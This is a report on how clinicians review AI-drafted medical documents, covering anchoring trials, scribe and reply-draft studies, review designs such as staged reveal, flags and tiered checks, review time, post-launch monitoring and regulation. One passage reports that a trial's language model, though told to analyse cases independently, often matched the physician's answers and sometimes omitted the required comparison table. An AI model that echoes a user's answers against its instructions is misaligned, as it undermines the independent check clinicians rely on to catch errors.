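Radiologists' final diagnoses agreed with the AI for 91% of findings when they saw its output from the start and for 89% when they committed to their own diagnoses first. Among findings on which experts usually agree, committing first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% where the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% where the AI was right. These differences are in the direction expected from anchoring, but they are small, and the study had few participants.

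The radiologists who committed first revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Many of the conflicting diagnoses they kept were probably wrong. Measured against the majority vote of at least ten other experts, the AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%. The two agreed on 89%. When they disagreed about whether a finding was present, exactly one of them was right, so the AI must have been right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements. The share was similar in the other group, which disagreed with the AI less often.

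This fits the prediction that people defend their first answers, although the radiologists may instead have paid little attention to advice that came after they had finished. They often spent little time on it, and they found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group.

### Language models and physicians

A limited search in October 2026 found one randomised trial that compares showing a language model's analysis before and after physicians give their own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written patient cases to diagnose in an hour. One group saw the analysis by a customised version of GPT-4 before giving their own. The other group first wrote down possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and next steps. They then pasted their answers into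 the system, which added its own analysis and was supposed to show a table of agreements and disagreements.

Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% before they had any AI help. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.

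This result is only weak evidence against commitment first. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so staying close to its answer was usually a good strategy. The trial did not plant wrong advice, and a design meant to protect people from errors can do little when the advice is nearly always better than their own answer.

The physicians who committed first were also far more willing to change their answers than the radiologists. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), which compares 46 physicians' answers with and without help from a language model, supports this. When a physician's unaided answer was wrong and the advice was right, the physician adopted the advice in 64.3% of cases. The radiologists did so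 in at most about 8%. One possible reason is that the physicians received an answer with cited sources, while the radiologists saw only a yes or no and a confidence score. If so, showing the source next to a mismatch should make clinicians more willing to correct themselves.

Everett and colleagues instructed the trial's model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it did not always do so. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 cases in which the physician went first, compared with only 3% of 29 matched cases in which the model had not seen a physician's answers. The trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), also reports that the system failed to show the comparison table in 10% of the clinician-first cases.

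The model should finish drafting a discharge summary before the doctor types anything, and it should never receive her entries. Otherwise, if she mistakenly enters "apixaban continued", the model might add apixaban to the medication list to match, and comparing the two would not reveal the dangerous error.

Some clinicians already work in this order without software that requires it. Trainee general practitioners in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, typically described forming their own diagnostic ideas before using a language model to check them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Interviews can't show how often they manage this.

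### Decisions are not drafts

All of these experiments tested decisions rather than proofreading. The radiologists had the same X-ray as the AI and answered the same 33 questions, so every disagreement was easy to see. A discharge summary contains dozens of statements, and the doctor has no prior opinion about most of them. Committing to an opinion on a few may not help her check the rest, and may even make her read them less carefully because she feels she has already done her part.

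However, a disagreement about a draft is often easier to settle than one about a diagnosis. If the doctor's answer differs from the draft on apixaban, an order in the chart can show which is right. This should make doctors less inclined to defend their first answer, provided they open the chart.

Few studies, if any, seem to have directly tested showing AI drafts in stages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies, and at least 20 of them did not test staged display. The review appeared in July 2025, so it leaves out later studies.

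One study in the review provides weak evidence that drafts influence what physicians write. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of reply to 100 invented patient messages: replies that radiation oncologists wrote on their own, GPT-4 drafts, and replies that the oncologists based on those drafts. The oncologists' replies were more consistent when they had a draft to work from. The drafts may have influenced what they chose to include, or may only have reminded them of the same sensible points. About 7% of the unedited drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death, so a draft's influence can be harmful.

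A planted-error study of staged reveal would need at least three groups: one that sees the draft immediately, one that sees it after a delay, and one that fills in fields during a delay of the same length. Without the second group, researchers could not tell whether any benefit came from filling in the fields or just from the extra time. They should count errors inside and outside the fields separately, along with any errors that the clinicians' own entries introduce.

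### The Dutch study of reply drafts

Letting clinicians choose between an AI draft and a blank reply has been studied in daily use. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at a Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024, during which they sent 919 replies. For each message, the clinician saw the patient's question and a GPT-4 draft, then started with either the draft or a blank reply.

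Clinicians started with the draft for 58% of the 919 replies, but in more than half of these cases they replaced nearly all of its text. Only 227 replies (25%) started from a draft and kept a substantial part of it. Use of the drafts varied widely between specialties. The orthopaedic surgeons started with the draft for every reply, and the oncologists for 21%.

The study measured adoption and time, but nobody recorded which drafts contained errors or checked the replies that clinicians sent. In one published example, the draft advised a patient to wait three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample, and the clinician's reply advised four. The clinician may have been correcting a mistake or thinking of a different test.

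The two groups of replies are also not comparable. Clinicians chose how to start, so they probably kept the better drafts and rejected the worse ones. The draft was on the screen when they chose, so replies started from a blank page were not independent of it. A physician might read a draft that doesn't address signs of a blood clot, dislike its tone, start from a blank page and overlook the signs too.

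Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues write that their results imply safe use, but the amount of editing clinicians did can't establish that. The hospital could run a better test with much the same software. For a random half of the messages, the software would hide the draft until the clinician had noted her main advice. Independent physicians would then check the replies.

### The cost in time

The main objection to commitment first, where clinicians write before they see the draft, is that it takes up the time the draft was supposed to save. Defenders reply that clinicians only need to fill in a few fields for the riskiest content, which takes seconds.

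The experiments on decisions give the objection limited support. The veterinary radiologists took about as long in either order, averaging 189 seconds per image when they saw the AI's output immediately and 191 when they committed to an answer first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took an average of 57 seconds longer when the physician went first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. But participants in both experiments had to produce complete answers in either order, so seeing the AI's output first saved them no writing time.

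The Dutch figures can be used to estimate roughly how long the fields in a draft would take to fill in. Replies started from a blank page had a median length of 34 words and took a median of 88 seconds to write, or about 2.6 seconds per word. At that pace, the doctor in the running example would need about 47 seconds to write her 18 words. If the draft saves her five minutes of writing, the fields take up about a sixth of that time. Looking up the past orders might take another two minutes, bringing the total to more than half of the time saved. But checking those orders is part of reviewing a medication list, so a doctor who signs without doing it saves those two minutes by leaving the review incomplete.

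The objection is much stronger for short replies. Dutch clinicians who made real use of a draft took a median total of 153 seconds, compared with 157 for replies started from blank. This four-second difference could be due to chance, and writing even one required sentence would take longer than that.

A reply could still have one field that needs only a click, where the clinician marks the patient's message as an emergency, as needing care today, or as routine before the draft appears. In Biro's experiment, a physician who had marked the message about the child with ketoacidosis as an emergency would have seen that the draft about a stomach bug clearly conflicted with her choice. The click would not help a physician who read the message too quickly to recognise the emergency, but it would at least make her think about urgency before the draft suggested a harmless explanation.

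## Review time, combined checks and rules for vendors

If a clinician needs eight seconds to check one statement, a hospital summary with 60 statements takes eight minutes to check in full, and ten selected statements take 80 seconds. Eight seconds is optimistic, since it allows just enough time to open a link, read a highlighted line and compare it with the draft. The clinicians who labelled statements for the VeriFact study had to search the chart themselves and took nearly two and a half minutes per statement. At that pace, ten statements would take about 24 minutes.

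The discharge summary in the running example has only eight statements that need checking, so the doctor could check them all in about a minute. Searching for omissions such as the apixaban would take more time.

### How long clinicians spend on visit notes

O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit a scribe's draft. They cite two studies for this figure, *The value of simulation testing for the evaluation of ambient digital scribes* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) and *The great scribe-off* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2025), but do not specify which one supplied the mean. A clinician who spent eight seconds on each statement could check about 33 in that time, but only if she changed nothing.

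Editing times in daily use look much shorter. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 93 seconds from the first edit to the last at a large Swedish healthcare provider. By this measure, a clinician who read the draft for three minutes and then corrected one dose would count as having edited for a second or two. The median also excludes 138,196 notes with no recorded edits, which clinicians may have accepted as they were, changed later in the record system or discarded.

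In a survey for the same study, 177 regular users estimated that a note took them 6.69 minutes before they had the scribe and 4.72 minutes with it. An eight-minute check would therefore take longer than the whole note by either estimate. Some of the researchers work for the scribe's vendor, though the one who ran the statistics does not.

A simulation in Toronto shows how a scribe can shift work instead of removing it. For *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) filmed nine primary care physicians, who each saw two simulated patients with a scribe and two without. The physicians typed for 99 seconds per visit with the scribe and 329 seconds without it. The paper's main result is a 69.1% reduction in documentation time, which includes typing, handwriting and pasting, but not reading.

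The physicians' work after the conversation increased from 155 to 209 seconds, although this difference could be due to chance, and the total length of the encounter did not change significantly. Without the scribe, the physicians did more than half of their typing while the patient was in the room. Physicians review a draft after the visit, when it is harder to ask the patient about a doubtful statement.

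### How much checking the saved time can pay for

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that a scribe saved emergency physicians 72.6 seconds of documentation per patient during their shifts. That figure already accounts for any review they did on shift, so an additional 80-second check would take longer than the time saved. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports that in an orthopaedic office, editing an AI note took 55 seconds on average, while documenting a visit without AI took 81. The 26-second difference is enough to check three more statements.

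A larger study by Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. That is enough time for two full checks of eight minutes each, or twelve of 80 seconds each.

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared AI-assisted and conventional notes by the same 164 emergency clinicians and found no significant difference in active editing time. The clinicians finished the AI-assisted notes hours earlier because they started them sooner. O'Kane and colleagues also found that time savings were more consistent in studies whose authors declared financial ties to the product.

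An employer may also fill the time a scribe saves with more appointments, leaving clinicians unable to use it for checking notes. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at the American health system Kaiser Permanente, spends time correcting his scribe's notes. He worries that management will schedule more patients because it expects the scribe to save time, according to HealthDay (2026).

### Replies to patients and the Dartmouth analysis

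A reply draft gives the clinician more to read before writing. In the Dutch study of reply drafts, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that clinicians took a median of 53 seconds to begin a reply when they used much of the draft, and 34 seconds when they started with a blank page. They then wrote for 74 seconds with the draft and 88 without, so the extra reading cancelled out the time saved in writing.

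TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study of more than 55,000 messages. Clinicians who used a draft saved about 20 seconds, but they used drafts for only about a fifth of replies. The researchers estimate that reading the draft as well as the patient's message increases reading time by 135%. Drafts also appear when clinicians do not want them. If one reply in five saves 20 seconds, the benefit disappears once unwanted drafts add five seconds to each of the other four.

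In July 2026, researchers at Dartmouth College warned that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. Their paper did not time any physicians. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the amount of editing by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written:

1. The software splits the clinician's reply into sentences.
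2. For each sentence, a language model looks for matching content in the AI draft.
3. A sentence with no match counts as text that the clinician would have to add.
4. Any content left over in the draft counts as text that she would have to delete.

The researchers paid clinicians to write careful replies to 300 real patient messages without the usual time pressure. They then tested three small language models with a simple prompt. On average, only 7% of the content in the models' drafts matched the clinicians' replies, and the drafts covered 26% of what the clinicians had written.

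These figures would describe real editing only if clinicians turned every draft into the reply they would have written themselves. A clinician may well accept a sound draft that differs from what she would have written, and she may leave an error uncorrected. Two clinicians would also answer the same message differently, so the researchers collected three replies to each of 40 messages to measure how closely clinicians' replies match.

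Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* leaves measuring actual editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and one of the researchers, guesses that a draft will bring a substantial benefit only if clinicians have to edit less than 30% of it.

### Which design can expose which fault

Doctors have so little time to review drafts that it matters which errors each design can bring to their attention. The table shows these errors for the running example.

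| Fault | Source links | Flags | List of omissions | Required acknowledgment | Staged reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: metoprolol 50 mg instead of 25 mg | Yes, if she opens the link and compares the doses | Yes, if the software checks the dose against the medication chart | By accident, if 25 mg appears as a missing fact | Yes, if the software compares doses | Only if she has to enter all current doses |
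| B: invented lung examination | Partly, because a missing link is a warning | Yes, if the software checks for support and not only for the model's uncertainty | No | No | Only if she has to enter examination findings |
| C: apixaban left out | No | No | Yes, if the software ranks the decision as important and sees that it is missing | Yes, if the comparison includes medicines from before admission | Yes, if she looks up past orders before filling in the field |
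| D: disproved penicillin allergy | Only if the link lists every mention of penicillin | Only if the search finds the clinic letter | Only if the software reads old letters | No | Only if she already knows the test result |

No single design reliably exposes the first three faults, but some pairs do. Flags based on a support check would mark the dose and the lung examination, and a required acknowledgment would cover the apixaban. That pair would still miss an omission unrelated to medicines, such as a test result due after the patient goes home, so the doctor would also need a list of omissions.

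### Errors that are already in the chart

Comparing a draft with its source can reveal an error only if the two differ, and in fault D they match. Every condition in the last row of the table therefore depends on information from outside the allergy list.

Software could look for such errors by comparing chart entries. It would extract every statement about penicillin, with its date and author, and a language model would judge whether any two conflict. The doctor would then see the allergy entry next to the letter that disproves it.

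Checking a chart of 1,000 statements for conflicts by comparing every pair would take 499,500 comparisons. If the software first sorted the statements into 100 topics of ten each and compared only within topics, it would need 4,500. Many of the apparent conflicts would be changes over time rather than errors, such as a different weight or dose in March and May. A check limited to allergies, past operations and long-term diagnoses should produce fewer false alarms.

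This check can run before there is an AI draft. If it had run when the clinic letter arrived two years ago, someone could have corrected the allergy list then, and every later draft would have started from the correct list. A limited search in October 2026 found no study that tested such a check as an aid to reviewing AI drafts.

The other safeguard is what patients and clinicians know. The doctor can ask the patient what happened when she took penicillin, and the patient may well remember the test. Clinicians can also think of questions that nobody has asked. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant, a question that comparing the draft with her message would not have prompted.

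### How designs help and hinder one another

Flags and links work well together because the doctor can use the flags to decide which links to open. In the earlier example, a 60-sentence summary has three wrong sentences, and the detector produces about eight flags, of which 2.4 are correct on average. In 80 seconds, the doctor can check all eight flagged sentences and two more. If she notices 90% of the errors she checks, she will find about 2.2 of the three on average. If she checked ten sentences at random instead, she would find only 0.45.

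A flag and a link can also mislead the doctor when used together. If the software correctly flags the lung examination but the link beside it opens the chest X-ray report, she may conclude that the flag was a false alarm. If the flag and the link rely on the same search, one bad search result can make both wrong, so they protect her less than two separate checks would.

Several designs may mark the same error. The wrong metoprolol dose could appear as a flag, a missing fact, a row in the medication table and a mismatch with the doctor's own entry. These four marks would make one error look like four and draw attention away from the single mark for apixaban. The software should merge them into one item that shows both doses and links to the medication chart.

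Adding another design brings less benefit when it helps reviewers find the same errors as the existing ones. If reviewers find 50% of the errors with one design and 40% with another, they could find anywhere from 50% to 90% with both. A hospital should test the combination it plans to use, because adding up the results of separate trials could greatly overstate the benefit.

If the doctor has to enter medication changes before she sees the draft, the required acknowledgment should reuse her answer. Otherwise she must answer about apixaban twice, and she may click through the second request without reading it. Alert fatigue grows with the number of interruptions, so limiting acknowledgments to severe items leaves her more patience for each one.

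### Checking by potential harm

Tiered checking requires more effort where an error could do more harm. In the running example, the doctor would have to respond to the differences in metoprolol and apixaban before signing. The software would flag the lung examination and show any related passages it could find. The follow-up appointment would have only a link.

Items can be ordered for review by a simple method: multiplying the chance of an error by the harm it could cause. Suppose a blood thinner's dose is wrong in 1% of drafts and the patient's occupation is wrong in 5%. If the hospital rates the harm at 100 points for the dose and 1 point for the occupation, the expected harm per draft is 1 point for the dose and 0.05 points for the occupation, so the dose comes first even though it is wrong less often.

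The software has to assign a tier before anyone knows whether a statement is wrong, and the kind of statement is an imperfect guide to how much harm an error could cause. Paracetamol would normally belong in a low tier, but an excessive dose could be very dangerous for a patient with liver disease. A patient's occupation may matter a lot if the patient drives a bus and has just had a seizure. Clinicians therefore need a way to move an item to a higher tier.

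Tiers should cover omissions as well as statements. At the rates O'Kane and colleagues cite, a 200-sentence consultation leads to roughly one serious omission. Hallucinated sentences are more often serious than omissions (44% could cause major harm), but they are much rarer, so a 30-sentence note would contain only about 0.2 serious ones. A clinician who spent her 80 seconds checking only the sentences in the draft would miss most of the serious errors.

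The timing of review also matters. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial scribes on scripts based on real consultations, and 88 of the 127 errors were omissions. The researchers point out that clinicians have to remember the conversation to spot an omission, which is harder after several more patients. A product could prompt clinicians about allergies and medication changes right after each visit and leave the less important wording for the end of the day.

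Some clinicians already use a rough form of tiering. According to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, they keep only the sections they consider reliable. Clinicians edited the assessment and plan most heavily, where they record what they think is wrong and what to do about it. If checking that section takes longer than writing it, a hospital can turn off AI drafting for it.

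### Monitoring after launch

A hospital can find out what reviewers miss by comparing a random sample of signed notes with their sources. For each sampled visit, it needs to keep the transcript, the unedited AI note and the final note, as researchers did at a Melbourne hospital for *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. The clinician removed any error that appears in the AI note but not in the final note, and missed any that appears in both. An error that appears only in the final note is probably the clinician's own.

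Small samples give only a rough estimate of how many signed notes contain a serious error. If five of 100 sampled notes do, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If 20 of 400 do, the range narrows to between 3% and 8%. But checking even 100 notes of 30 statements each would take about 120 hours at the pace of the clinicians in the VeriFact study. Software can narrow the search, but people should also check some of the notes it passes to find out which errors it misses.

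Vendors often monitor signals that are easier to collect. According to HealthDay, Abridge, which supplies Boyer's scribe, says it tests new versions against old ones and then tracks clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments. This feedback can reveal a sudden drop in quality, but not errors that clinicians miss. The Swedish provider's site managers can see how often clinicians edit notes and transfer them to the record. Sanmark and colleagues also describe monthly audits for hallucinations and omissions, which measure errors more directly.

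A hospital can compare two versions of a review screen by giving each version to a random half of its clinicians and checking a sample of signed notes from both halves for errors. The language model has to stay the same during the comparison. If the vendor introduces a new model with a new screen, fewer errors in the signed notes could just mean that the drafts improved. The hospital should also record review time, because a screen that helps clinicians catch more errors may be impractical if it adds five minutes per note.

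### What regulators ask for

Regulators could require a feature, such as source links, or require a test of whether the feature helps clinicians catch errors. They could also rely on clinicians to review the drafts.

The United States has no federal safeguard to vet scribe software, according to Raj Ratwani, a MedStar Health safety researcher quoted by HealthDay. He and the other researchers who tested the two commercial scribes note that the burden of testing falls on health facilities.

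The US health department has proposed dropping some requirements for electronic health records. One requires developers to test their products with clinicians, an approach known as user-centred design. Another provides for "model cards", which let clinicians look up how an AI tool was developed and tested. As HealthDay describes them, neither requires evidence that reviewers catch errors in AI drafts.

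The proposal was not final when HealthDay reported on it on 14 May 2026, though public comment had closed in February. The government argues that fewer requirements will increase competition and that few clinicians used the model cards. Hospital and physician groups object that clinicians need the information to judge whether a tool is safe. The proposal's effect on testing is also disputed. Leigh Burchell, an executive at the record vendor Altera Digital Health, reads the proposal as still requiring developers to test their products but no longer requiring them to report the results.

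The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, comes closer to asking for a review feature. By law, some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and FDA guidance explains how the agency applies this exemption. A source link is one way to show that basis, but the condition doesn't address how many errors clinicians find when they review it. It also concerns recommendations, which a plain visit note may not contain. Sanmark and colleagues note that AI scribes generally do not count as medical devices in the United States.

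NHS England, which runs England's public health service, issued guidance on ambient scribes in 2025. O'Kane and colleagues report that it requires a risk assessment before a scribe is used and also covers data protection and continued monitoring. Separate safety standards apply to suppliers and to the organisations that use their products, and suppliers can certify themselves for a public register. They mention no requirement for a particular checking screen or for testing one. Clinicians remain responsible for the final record.

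The Swedish scribe is a class I medical device under European Union rules, and its vendor had to assess the risks and document how it reduces them. Clinicians cannot transfer a note to the record until a review period has passed. The pause resembles a required acknowledgment, but a clinician can wait without reading the note. Sanmark and colleagues measured time and clinicians' experience, but not whether the pause led anyone to correct more errors.

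When a hospital buys a product, its contract could require the vendor to provide results from a study that planted errors in drafts and measured how many of them reviewers caught on the product's actual review screen. The contract could also require access to unedited drafts for audits and notice before the model or the screen changes.
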